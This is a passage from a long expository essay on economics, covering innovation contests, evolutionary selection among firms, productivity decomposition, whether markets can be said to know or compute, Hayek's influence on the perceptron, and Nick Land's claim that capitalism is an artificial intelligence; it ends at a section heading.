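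A single organisation could do better by trying one method at a time and stopping once a method saves more than about 76,000. On average, it would make 2.7 attempts and gain about 76,000 after costs, compared with 66,000 for three attempts at once. But trying methods one at a time takes longer, and the calculation assumes that one organisation would come up with ideas as varied as those of separate firms.

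### More rivals, less effort

The chair example assumes that firms try equally hard however many rivals they have. But someone with little chance of winning may not bother. For this reason, economists had mostly advised sponsors of innovation contests to limit entry, and in some models the ideal number of contestants is two. Sponsors often did the opposite. In 1418 the builders of Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way of building its dome. They received more than a dozen designs and chose the one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

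Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects with data from TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The data covered 9,661 contests but only 645 problems, because several groups of different sizes worked on the same problem at the same time. They also included the skill level and score of every contestant, including the losers.

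When there were more competitors, scores fell across the whole range, as they would if people made less effort. The best score fell less than the rest, because a larger group was more likely to include someone who did exceptionally well. The two effects were similar in size, and which was larger depended on the problem. Boudreau and colleagues treated a problem as more uncertain if its solution drew on more areas of knowledge, since such problems have no standard approach. For these problems, adding competitors raised the best score and discouraged people less. For routine problems, the loss of effort mattered more.

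This is good evidence for the value of independent attempts, and it shows that researchers can do what Hayek thought impossible. They did not need to know every possible solution, only how the results changed with the number of rivals. But TopCoder sets the problem and scores the answers, while a chair maker has to guess which problem is worth solving and may wait years to find out whether customers agree.

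The same tension may exist in whole industries. Pedro Bento's 2013 working paper *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, which takes its title from Hayek, models firms that don't know in which direction to innovate. The model can account for two findings that seem to conflict. Productivity in an industry tends to grow faster with more competition, while innovation by the individual firm first rises with competition and then falls. An industry can progress faster even if each firm innovates less, because it gets the best of more attempts. Antitrust policy still slows growth in the model, so the value of many attempts is not by itself an argument for breaking up large firms.

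Rivalry can also make people hurry. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get most of the credit if they publish first. Taking longer lets them improve their work but gives a rival time to publish before them. Using objective quality measures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, Hill and Stein found that the proteins with the most scientific promise attracted the most competition, and that scientists finished those structures sooner and at lower quality.

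The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was partly responsible, even if promising proteins are also harder to work on. In structural biology, competition harmed quality most where good work would have been most useful. The contests on TopCoder could not have revealed this harm, because everyone there had the same deadline.

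### When a discovery hurts other people

A new fact can benefit the person who finds it and harm others. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, argues that Hayek missed this because he left technology out. Hayek's lecture deals with what Witt calls situational knowledge, such as which plans will work given what is currently scarce. Firms also compete by creating technological knowledge, meaning new products and methods, whose consequences are much harder to foresee.

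Some of the losses fall on competitors and their workers. Witt accepts that the total gains from an innovation are usually larger than these losses, but the gains and losses go to different people. Suppose ten workers earn 30,000 each, and a new machine raises the pay of nine to 34,000 and cuts the tenth's to 10,000. Average pay rises to 31,600. If nobody knows who the tenth will be, a cautious worker might still prefer to do without the machine, or might want insurance, but no company sells insurance against inventions that don't exist yet. Hayek thought that demands for "social justice" were mostly attempts by particular groups to protect their position. Witt suggests that when voters support unemployment benefits and similar payments, they are partly buying the insurance that the market can't provide.

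Kirzner had already given what is probably the best reply on behalf of the innovators. In his view, the carriage makers' losses had in a sense occurred when they invested in a method that was already out of date. He compares the car makers to a doctor who finds a serious heart condition in a patient who seemed healthy, since the doctor obviously didn't cause the condition. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the patient would have been ill without the doctor, whereas the carriage makers would have kept their income if nobody had built a car. Kirzner's argument is a good reason not to protect carriage making, but it doesn't justify denying help to the carriage makers.

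His reply also doesn't cover harm to people outside the industry. Witt's example is chlorofluorocarbons, cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and hairspray. Scientists learned that these gases were damaging the ozone layer only years after they had come into wide use. A government can tax a known harm or make firms pay for permits, but it can't do either for a harm that nobody has thought of. So either innovators are free to impose unknown risks on others, or the state has to forbid a great deal that would have turned out to be harmless. Witt argues that Hayek's liberalism offers no way to weigh these claims in advance, and that the decision is left to voters, who will make it according to their attitudes to risk.

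A state laboratory might have introduced the same gases and been just as ignorant, since new things bring ignorance under any economic system. But competition affects how quickly a new material spreads, and a firm that pauses for more tests may lose the market to one that doesn't, much as a careful biologist may lose the credit. Witt also notes that the danger depends on how new a thing is. A new chair design calls for much less caution than a new material or a technology with several interacting parts.

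## How competition selects among firms

The baker who left her dough overnight has so far helped only her own customers. Her method spreads if other bakers copy it or if her bakery grows by taking their customers, and growth can spread it even if nobody knows why it works.

### Profit without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, took this argument to its limit by imagining people with no foresight at all. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the petrol is moved to another road, the traffic shifts there too, although no traveller has changed course.

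He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use more machines and fewer workers now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. A few years later the average firm has fewer workers per machine, as economists would predict, even though no individual firm has changed its workforce in response to the higher wage.

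Alchian then added deliberate choice to his account. Managers who can't foresee the results of their choices copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how customary mark-ups and advertising budgets arise. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

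In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that a firm prospers and expands when its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do, even if its owner decides by habit or chance, and that it loses resources otherwise. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, much as they could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knew the mathematics.

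Alchian had made a weaker claim, that a firm only has to make a profit to survive. It therefore only needs to be better than its actual rivals, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now say his article supports their side.

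### What selection needs in order to work

In his 1964 Yale dissertation, the American economist Sidney Winter used simple models of an evolving industry to test Friedman's argument. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

One main assumption behind this argument is that firms keep doing what made them succeed. If a baker sets her prices by tossing a coin every month, a lucky month may pay for a second shop, but she has no good pricing method to use there. Friedman therefore undermines his own argument when he allows for decisions made by chance. The other main assumption is that firms use their profits to grow. If the baker with the best bread spends her profits on a house, her method stays in one shop.

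Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, showed that selection can favour profit maximisers and still leave the economy inefficient. In their first model, firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Under reasonable conditions, firms that maximise profit drive out those that don't, provided all the firms' owners are equally patient. But as the successful firms grow, they change the prices that made them successful. Prices can then cycle forever, and the economy can keep wasting resources even when only profit maximisers survive.

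Friedman's argument is weaker still if firms can raise money from investors. When markets are incomplete, investors with mistaken beliefs can grow richer, as the farmer who overestimated droughts did, and can keep bad firms in business by continuing to fund them.

### Routines as the carriers of know-how

Selection may depend on firms behaving consistently. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) proposed that routines keep firms' behaviour consistent. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as checking deliveries or deciding when to reorder flour. Routines last because much of the know-how in them is tacit, which also makes them hard for rivals to copy exactly. When results disappoint, a firm searches for a better routine but may not find one.

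In a 1967 talk, later reissued as *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 2004), Winter worked out what it means for a firm to know a technique. Standard theory describes baking a cake by its ingredients, including hours of labour and oven time. But someone with all the ingredients may still be unable to bake, because knowing how to bake means knowing the sequence of operations. Even a recipe leaves out some of this knowledge, because an instruction like "stir until thick" is easy to demonstrate but laborious to explain fully in words.

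Knowledge in a large firm is also spread across many people. Each worker responds to a signal, such as a half-finished car arriving on the line, with something from their own repertoire, and the result signals the next worker. So a company can build a car even though nobody in it could explain the whole process. This is Hayek's dispersed knowledge within a single firm, where routines do much of the coordinating that prices do between firms.

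A firm also knows some techniques better than others. When a manager orders staff to follow an established production plan, the result is roughly what the manager expects. Winter contrasts this with a president who has been reading about advances in refrigeration and asks the research director for a cheaper way to make popsicles. Selection can act reliably on the established plan, but it can act on the popsicle process only after somebody has developed one.

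### The replicator equation

Biologists and economists describe selection with the replicator equation. In its simplest form, a firm's market share *s* changes in each period by

Δ*s* = *A* × *s* × (*f* − average *f*),

where *f* is the firm's fitness, *A* sets the speed of selection, and the average counts each firm in proportion to its share. A firm fitter than the average grows, and one less fit shrinks.

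Suppose three bakeries, Ash, Birch and Cole, start with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market and bake 10, 12 and 15 loaves per hour of work. If loaves per hour is their fitness, the average fitness at the start is (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 12) + (0.2 × 15) = 11.6. Ash is 1.6 below the average, so if *A* is 0.05, it loses 0.05 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.04, or four percentage points of the market.

| Bakery | Loaves per hour | Share at start | After one period | After two periods |
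|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Birch | 12 | 30.0% | 30.6% | 30.9% |
| Cole | 15 | 20.0% | 23.4% | 27.2% |
| Average loaves per hour | | 11.60 | 11.78 | 11.98 |

The town's bakers become more productive on average, although no bakery has improved. In each period the average rises by *A* times the variance of fitness, which measures how much the bakeries differ (at first, 0.05 × 3.64 = 0.18). Selection therefore uses up the variety it depends on and stops once all the bakeries are alike. Birch grows for three periods, then starts to shrink because the average has passed 12.

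The wealth of the bettors Ines, Jon and Kim followed the same equation. *A* was 1 divided by the price, and each bettor's fitness was the probability they had given to the actual outcome, so fitness measured accuracy, at least for that day's bet. If economists define a firm's fitness as whatever makes it grow, the equation is true of any industry and explains nothing. To test whether markets select good firms, they have to measure quality separately and see whether it predicts growth.

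### Splitting productivity growth into its parts

The usual measure of quality is productivity, or output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker, while multifactor productivity compares output with labour, capital and materials together. An industry's productivity *P* is the average of its producers' productivity *p*, weighted by their shares *s*. Its growth has five parts:

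- **Within:** the sum of *s* × Δ*p*, which is what improvement would have added if shares had stayed the same.
- **Between:** the sum of (*p* − *P*) × Δ*s*, which is positive if producers that started above the average gained share.
- **Cross:** the sum of Δ*p* × Δ*s*, which is positive if the producers that improved also gained share.
- **Entry:** the final share of each newcomer times its productivity minus *P*.
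- **Exit:** the starting share of each producer that closed times *P* minus its productivity.

*P* is the industry's productivity at the start. Suppose that ten years later Ash has closed. Birch has improved from 12 loaves to 13 and has 40 percent of the market, Cole still makes 15 and has 30 percent, and a newcomer makes 14 and has the other 30 percent. Average productivity has risen by 2.3, from 11.6 to 13.9. Of that rise, the within part is 0.30, the between part 0.38, the cross part 0.10, entry 0.72 and exit 0.80. The bakeries' own improvement accounts for only about an eighth of the growth.

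### What the measurements show

In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) applied this method to census data on American factories from 1977 to 1987. Multifactor productivity in the average industry grew by about 10 percent over the decade, and output per hour by about 21 percent. They also tried a second method, which weights each factory's improvement by its average share over the period and so has no separate cross part.

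| Measure and method | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor, starting shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor, average shares | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour, starting shares | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour, average shares | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

The contribution of net entry (entry and exit together) is much the same in every row, but the rest depends on the method. Measurement error explains part of the difference. If a factory overstates its output in the final year, both its productivity and its share seem to have risen, which inflates the cross part. But some of the difference is real. American steel mills cut their workforces drastically in this period and became much more productive, so their falling share of employment partly reflected their improvement.

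Selection seems to account for a larger share of productivity growth in bad times. By the average-share method, improvement within factories accounted for about half of multifactor productivity growth in five-year periods that ended in or near a slump, and nearly 80 percent in the recovery from 1982 to 1987. Selection also accounts for a larger share over longer periods, because newcomers need time to grow. In the studies Foster and her co-authors reviewed, new American factories had about 1 percent of manufacturing employment after one year, and factories up to ten years old had 26 percent.

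Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied more recent data on about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries, mostly for 2000 to 2007. They used average shares to split labour productivity growth into growth within firms and shifts of employment between firms, but could not measure entry and exit. In the median industry, the shifts between firms contributed 10 percent of the growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. The rest came from within firms. Selection was no stronger in the United States and Britain, which have a reputation for freer markets, though the American sample included only listed companies.

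They also tested whether productive firms grow faster. Productivity accounted for between 14 and 19 percent of the variation in firms' sales growth, depending on the country, and they thought these figures were more likely too high than too low. Almost all of the effect came from recent changes in productivity. A firm that had just improved tended to grow, but having been more productive than its rivals for years added little to a firm's growth. This fits poorly with the replicator equation, in which Cole keeps gaining share as long as it stays ahead. Large productivity gaps can therefore persist. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as one equally far below it.

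One reason may be that Winter's second condition often fails. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) reports that more efficient firms in Italy and France earned persistently higher profits, but that neither efficiency nor profit was strongly related to growth.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from manufacturing. The pattern was very different in American retailing, where Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that virtually all productivity growth in the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and much less productive ones closing. But many of these changes happened within companies, as when a chain replaces an old shop with a better one, so managers did part of the selecting.

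In manufacturing, learning inside firms has usually accounted for more productivity growth than selection has, and among established firms it has accounted for far more. In American retailing, nearly all the growth came from new shops replacing old ones. These figures show where growth occurred but not what caused it. If Birch improves its ovens because it fears losing customers to Cole, the gain counts as "within", even though competition brought it about. Competitive pressure can therefore be strong even when selection in the data is weak.

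### When fitness and merit differ

Even where selection is strong, it may favour the wrong firms. Here, a firm has merit if it gives people things they value at a low cost to everyone affected. Fitness and merit differ whenever a firm can earn money without doing this.

Market power lets a firm charge more without producing more, which distorts measurements of productivity. Most studies measure output in money, so a high price can look like high productivity. If two bakeries each make ten loaves an hour, but one has no competitors nearby and charges 4 a loaf instead of 3, it will appear to be a third more productive. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two common revenue-based measures for American manufacturers. Both measures had similar relationships with growth and survival, but the choice between them greatly affected assessments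 of how well the economy allocates its resources.

Friedman acknowledged that a firm can survive losses if it gets resources from outside. A subsidised firm's survival shows that it has satisfied whoever pays the subsidy. That may be a good sign if the subsidy rewards a benefit customers don't pay for, such as a bus service to a remote village, but a bad one if the firm receives it because its owner is related to an official.

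Long survival can also be luck, as Alchian showed with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years roughly a hundred pairs are still playing, and if their heirs continue the game, around ten pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's age is therefore weak evidence of its quality unless one knows how many similar firms started out. If 1,000 firms each have an even chance of a good year, about one of them can be expected to have ten good years in a row.

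Selection favours the worse firm when some of the costs of production fall on other people. Suppose a filter would cost a dye works 5 per roll of cloth and prevent 12 worth of damage to a fishery downstream. A works without the filter can charge less and take customers from one that has it, although each roll it sells costs society 7 more. If the replicator equation describes this industry, average pollution per roll rises every year.

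Fraud can spread in the same way. Suppose a baker earns an extra 100 a year by mixing something cheap into her flour, inspectors catch one cheat in ten each year, and the fine is 500. Cheating then pays 50 a year on average, and about 35 percent of cheats escape the inspectors for a decade. Honest bakers who imitate their most profitable rivals may copy the fraud, perhaps believing it is normal. Competition protects customers poorly when the harm takes years to show, as with a pension fund, and better when they can quickly judge what they have bought and often buy again, as with stale bread.

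By itself, a firm's survival is therefore good evidence only that its income has covered the costs it had to pay, under the conditions and against the rivals it has met so far. It is not evidence about methods nobody has tried. It becomes evidence of merit to the extent that customers can judge the product and go elsewhere, the firm pays for the harm it does, and nobody else is keeping it in business. Luck is a less likely explanation for a practice's success if many unrelated firms have done well with it in different conditions. A practice that passes these tests deserves some respect even if nobody can explain it, and a manager who wants to abolish it would be wise to try doing without it in one branch first.

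## Whether a market can be said to know or compute

A bakery can succeed because of a kitchen habit that nobody there has noticed, and a price can combine clues that no single trader has all of. People may naturally say that the bakery or the market knows something. If that is literally true, it might give people a reason to trust a price over the judgement of a doctor or an official.

### Knowledge without a knower

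Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires at least believing it and being right by more than luck. The tin market has no mind of its own, so it cannot hold beliefs, although tin traders do. By this standard, "the market knows that tin is scarce" is false, however well the market works.

Hayek's friend Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist without a knower. In a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he gave the example of a computer that prints books of logarithms, many of which nobody ever reads. Popper argued that the books still contain knowledge because somebody could read and use them. Knowledge in this sense consists of problems, arguments and theories, including false ones. A betting market fits this fairly well, since a price of 0.59 for a ticket on rain is easy to read as a forecast. The price of tin fits less well, because it records only that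 somebody traded at that price, and a reader needs a theory of why prices move to interpret it as a statement about scarcity.

Another option is to treat the traders as a group with beliefs of its own. In the simplest version, a group believes whatever most of its members believe. But when Ines, Jon and Kim bet on rain, the price was 0.59, and none of them thought that was the probability. In the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's subtler version, a group believes something if its members have jointly committed to standing by it. A hiring committee can believe that a candidate is the best even if most members privately prefer someone else. Traders make no such commitment, and often trade because they disagree.

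An organisation may also have pieces of knowledge that nobody has put together. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a program keeps deleted data for 72 hours, but sees this as a technical detail. Managers may know which users this could harm, but not that the program keeps the data. Gogoll writes that the organisation as a whole may then have the knowledge it needs for an ethical decision. But if nobody combines the pieces, the organisation will act as it would without that knowledge.

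On a functional view, a system knows whatever reliably guides its responses, whether or not it believes anything. Hayek held a view like this about minds. Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, quotes his 1969 statement that an organism's knowledge of the world consists in "the action patterns which the stimuli tend to evoke". By this standard, the tin market knows about shortages, since people use less tin when it becomes scarcer. A thermostat also knows the temperature, and many philosophers would say this proves the standard is too low. The standard does no harm as long as people remember that "knows" then means only that something reliably guides the system's responses.

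A related view attributes the knowledge to people. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful person who relies on it. Gralke similarly interprets Hayek's market as something that extends each person's thinking. On this interpretation, the manager of a canning company knows about tin with the help of its price, much as a pilot knows the altitude from a gauge.

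### A lucky price, a bubble and a medicine

Suppose a false rumour that a tin mine has flooded pushes up the price. On the same day another mine of the same size really floods, but no trader hears of it. The price is now exactly right, and manufacturers save the right amount of tin. Popper's view treats this price like any other, because his kind of knowledge doesn't have to be well founded. If every trader believed the rumour, the group had a belief, but it was false and about the wrong mine. On the functional view, the market did not know of the shortage, because the price would have been the same if the second mine had not flooded. The verdict is less clear if such rumours are right nine times out of ten, because the market then responds reliably in general and was merely lucky this time.

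In a bubble, people pay more for something than they think it is worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Suppose the rent from a flat justifies a price of 200,000, but flats sell for 300,000. Every buyer may know this, so the price is not a belief they share, and asking them would be a better way to learn what they believe. Popper could call the price a mistaken conjecture that others can criticise by selling, although people who own no flats have few ways to do that. On the functional view the answer is mixed, because the price responds reliably to what the next buyer will pay but not to what tenants will pay. Builders who respond to the price by putting up more flats may therefore be unable to fill them.

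A harder case is a medicine that costs 20 a dose to make. Of the 10,000 people who need it, 2,000 can pay 30 and the other 8,000 can pay no more than 5. If competition keeps the price at 20, firms sell 2,000 doses. If the disease then spreads among the poorer group, so that 16,000 of them need the medicine, neither sales nor the price changes. If the number of richer patients doubles instead, sales double. The market responds to what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the medicine. The same weighting by budget determined who got the bread in the Fisher market.

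On the functional view, the market does not know about the 16,000. Popper's view gives much the same result, since the sales ledgers contain a true record of who bought the medicine and nothing about anyone else. The patients and their doctors do know, and most people in the trade may know too, in which case the group knows on the simplest account of group belief. But this knowledge does not affect what firms make. Gogoll makes a similar point about ethical knowledge inside companies, where there is no equivalent of the price system to bring it together.

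A defender of markets could point out that firms would quickly supply the poor patients' doses if a government or charity paid for them. That may be good policy, but the government or charity would have to learn of the need in some other way, such as from doctors.

### Preferences that prices help to create

The Raven's *The Epistemic Seduction of Markets* describes an argument that still attracts many thinkers: consumers know their own preferences best, producers know best what they can provide, and markets use both kinds of knowledge. The argument assumes that people have their preferences before they trade.

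Kiesling doubts that people could say, when simply asked, what they would pay for a can of flavoured sparkling water. They find out when they have to choose, for example at an airport where a can costs $1.99 and the fountain is free, or at a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Kiesling takes this as a reason to rely on markets, since nobody can collect preferences that don't exist yet. This is a good argument against planning by questionnaire, but it also means that buyers form their preferences at the counter, with the price in view, so a sale doesn't reveal a preference they already had.

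A price can also change how people understand a choice. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini arranged for several day-care centres in Haifa to introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, probably because parents began to see extra time as something they could buy. When the centres dropped the fine, parents were still late as often as before. Anyone using the fine to measure how much parents valued punctuality would have been measuring something the fine had changed.

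This is less of a problem for the tin example. How thick a can's coating must be depends on chemistry, and the price only gives the manufacturer a reason to find out.

### What it takes to compute

A pocket calculator computes without knowing anything, so a market might compute even if it cannot know. But it is hard to define computing in a way that doesn't cover everything. Under one definition, a system computes whenever someone can match its successive states with the steps of a calculation. The American philosopher John Searle argued that the wall behind him would then be running a word processor, because it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program.

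In an essay for the art journal e-flux, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli also rejects the idea that everything computes. He says the water molecules in the ocean do not compute, because computing means extracting valuable information and discarding the rest. That definition seems too narrow, since a calculator that kept every digit would still be computing.

Chalmers and others have a better answer to Searle, which is that the match must also hold for inputs the system never received. Someone could label successive states of a wall 4.00, 4.50 and 4.72, like the first prices in the bread example. But if buyer A had had 90 to spend instead of 60, the price of bread would have moved towards 7 instead of 5, while the wall would have gone through the same states.

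*Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) gives the textbook definition of a finite automaton, a very simple kind of computer. It has possible states, possible inputs, rules for moving between states, a starting state, and acceptable end states. An auctioneer who adjusts the price of bread can meet this definition. The states are prices in whole cents up to some limit, and the inputs are the number of loaves people ask for. The starting price and the rule for changing it are the same as before, and the process ends when the shortage is too small to change the price by a cent. So Lange's board would literally have computed. A modern stock exchange also computes, since its machines match bids with offers by fixed rules.

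In most markets nobody follows a fixed rule. A baker may raise her prices because she keeps running out of bread or because she is in a bad mood, and the same two people may agree on different prices when they haggle on different days. This doesn't rule out computation, because some computer programs also use random numbers, and extra buyers still tend to raise the price. The traders don't have to do the calculating either, since even random bidding can bring prices close to equilibrium. Caton argues that Hayek thought of people as automata, each surrounded by other automata. That would make a market a network of computers, but it would not settle whether the network as a whole has a task.

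An ordinary market lacks a definite problem to solve. If a calculator gives 54 for 7 × 8, it has made a mistake, because its makers built it to multiply. But when prices never settle in Scarf's economy, it is unclear whether the market has failed to compute an equilibrium or has correctly computed a cycle. In a late essay quoted in *The Eye of the Master* (Pasquinelli, 2023), Lange called the market one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations, assuming that the prices converge. The designers of a market such as an auction for radio licences, however, decide what it is supposed to achieve, so they can tell when it gives a wrong answer.

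### Hayek's theory of mind and the perceptron

Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network, and he also had a network theory of the brain. In 1920 he worked in Zurich for the neurologist Constantin von Monakow, who thought that memory and other functions are spread across the whole brain. Hayek published his own theory in 1952 as *The Sensory Order*, which argues that the mind works by classifying, and that events belong to the same class if they have the same effect. He illustrated this with a simple telephone exchange in which signals on several wires ring the same bell, though the wires have nothing else in common.

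Like the bell, the price of tin makes buyers respond in the same way to a flooded mine and a new use for tin. This illustrates fairly well what a market can know on the functional view.

Pasquinelli argues that Hayek's psychology and economics shaped each other, and that both fed into early neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI models. In his account, Hayek took the idea of knowledge spread across a market from Monakow's idea of functions spread across a brain, and then used his theory of mind to make free markets look natural. Hayek could have taken the idea from Monakow, since he worked in Zurich 25 years before his essay on the use of knowledge, but he could also have got it from arguing with socialists about planning. Pasquinelli's evidence for influence in the other direction, from markets to the brain, includes a 1977 talk in which Hayek said he liked to compare the flow of nerve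 impulses to a stock of capital that takes in inputs and gives out a stream of outputs. This is weak evidence of where the theory of mind came from, because Hayek gave the talk 25 years after publishing the theory in The Sensory Order.

The link to neural networks is easier to check. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a network of simple cells that learned to give the same response to similar patterns of light. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, complained that Hayek and others who wrote about real brains were inexact and far from rigorous, but found the work of Hayek and the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb the most suggestive for his own. He listed five assumptions that he shared with Hebb, Hayek and two others:

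- The connections that matter most for learning are largely random at birth.
- Activity changes the cells, so that a stimulus may later produce a different response.
- Similar stimuli come to activate the same cells, and dissimilar ones different cells.
- Reward and punishment can help or hinder this process.
- What counts as similar depends on the network and its surroundings, not on the stimuli alone.

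In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt wrote that Hebb and Hayek had heavily influenced his basic philosophical approach. He took his model of the individual cell from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had described networks of artificial neurons in 1943.

So Hayek influenced an important early neural network, but through his psychology, and these passages do not mention prices or markets. One version of the perceptron resembles a market, because active cells gain strength at the expense of inactive ones while the total stays constant, much as money moved between the bettors on rain. But Rosenblatt explained this as competition between cells for metabolic materials. Pasquinelli himself says it would be too simple to call Hayek the inventor of this approach. Even if the perceptron had come straight from Hayek's economics, that would not show that markets think, because a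 machine can have features that the thing it was modelled on lacks.

### Moving knowledge from people to the market

The historians of economics Mirowski and Nik-Khah argue in *The Knowledge We Have Lost in Information* that economists gradually lost interest in what people consciously know and came to see markets as processors of information. In a related essay, *The Ghosts of Hayek in Orthodox Microeconomics*, they find the same change in Hayek. In 1945 he wrote of knowledge scattered among people. By 1952 he thought much of it was tacit, so that people could not fully examine even their own. From 1968, as Mirowski and Nik-Khah read him, he placed knowledge in the market, beyond the reach of any individual.

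They find a similar progression among economists who design markets. Hurwicz and his colleagues assumed that people know what they want and that the government has to find this out. The Stanford economist Robert Wilson and his students studied bidders who are unsure what a thing is worth even to themselves and who learn by bidding.

Suppose three firms want the right to drill in an oil field. Their surveys put its value at 60, 80 and 100 million, and the average of the three is correct. In an auction with a rising price, the firm with the lowest estimate drops out at 60 million. The middle firm now knows that one estimate was 60. If the last rival's estimate matched its own, the field would be worth (60 + 80 + 80)/3, or about 73.3 million, so it drops out there. The winner can work out both rivals' estimates from when they stopped bidding, and learns that the field is worth 80 million, not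 100.

Experimental economists expected even less of the traders. Charles Plott wrote that a market in many ways resembles a set of computers that together calculate a price nobody knows beforehand. Vernon Smith wrote that computer networks had helped people reach outcomes "they did not need to understand". Nik-Khah and Mirowski object on political grounds. They argue that if the market knows what people cannot, people become its weak link, and economists can then offer to replace the judgement of regulators, company boards and even voters with markets that economists design and most of the public can't follow.

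The quotations show that economists did change how they talk about markets, but in their models, knowledge mostly remains with people. In the oil auction, the winning firm ends up knowing more than it did before. Hayek's 1968 lecture doesn't clearly support the critics either. If competition brings out facts that nobody would otherwise know, somebody presumably knows them afterwards. The ability to spot opportunities, which he described in the lecture, also belongs to people, who use the market to learn what others want.

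Hayek's defenders share part of the complaint. In *Knowledge Lost in Information* (2017), an essay for the online forum Liberty Matters, Boettke agrees that economists left out how people learn when they turned Hayek's argument into models of information. He also distinguishes the local knowledge people use within a market from the general patterns an economist can learn about it. Roger Koppl, in another essay for the forum (2017), adds that the knowledge people use is often tacit and grows as work becomes more specialised. An economy can therefore depend on far more knowledge than anyone could write down, but people still hold all of it. Duddy (2025), who also writes in the Austrian tradition, wants economists to treat the human mind as a basic unit of analysis.

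Kiesling argues that Hayek's problem was never mainly one of computation, because faster computers do not give anyone access to other people's minds, and a human mind cannot fully understand even itself. Hayek had argued in 1952 that no brain could completely explain its own workings. Caton reports that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky rejected this in 1961, arguing that a general-purpose machine with enough external storage can answer any question about a description of itself that a larger machine could. Minsky's reply seems right about machines that have such a description, but nobody has one of a single human mind, let alone millions. Prices have the same limit. As Kiesling says, they reflect only people's decisions about whether to buy or sell, so they cannot reflect everything people know or want.

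### The weakest reading that is true

A market can be said to know a fact if this means only that trading reliably leads people to act much as they would if they knew it, and that they would act differently if the fact were false. Nobody has to know the fact, and the market doesn't need to have beliefs. A market computes in the sense that trading turns people's wants, skills and money into prices and allocations, which would have been different given different wants, skills or money. Whether the result solves a particular problem, such as finding an efficient allocation, has to be tested.

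On this reading, saying that a market knows makes sense only if we say what it knows. The market for the medicine knows how many people will pay 20 for a dose, but not how many are ill. To show that a price is a better guide than a doctor's judgement, someone would first have to show that the price responds to what the doctor is trying to judge.

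## The claim that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that markets do far more than compute. In a conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said that the idea in the title had guided his work for twenty years. "Teleological" means concerned with ends or purposes, so the title means only that capitalism and AI have the same end. Land usually means more than this, and in a 2017 interview quoted in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), he called them the same phenomenon and the same process.

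In a 1993 essay, Nick Land described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. He left the University of Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai, according to d'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*. He has since become a leading writer of neoreaction, an authoritarian far-right movement. Related ideas have spread in Silicon Valley, where the investor Marc Andreessen wants a "techno-capital upward spiral" to continue forever, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*.

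The 2014 talk contains little argument. Land observes that people who build self-organising machines and people who want unregulated markets keep using the same ideas, such as spontaneous order, and asks whether it is still useful to separate the two subjects. But one description can fit very different things, as when the same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a circuit. His fuller case is spread over several texts and relies on earlier writers.

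### Marx, Böhm-Bawerk, and Deleuze and Guattari

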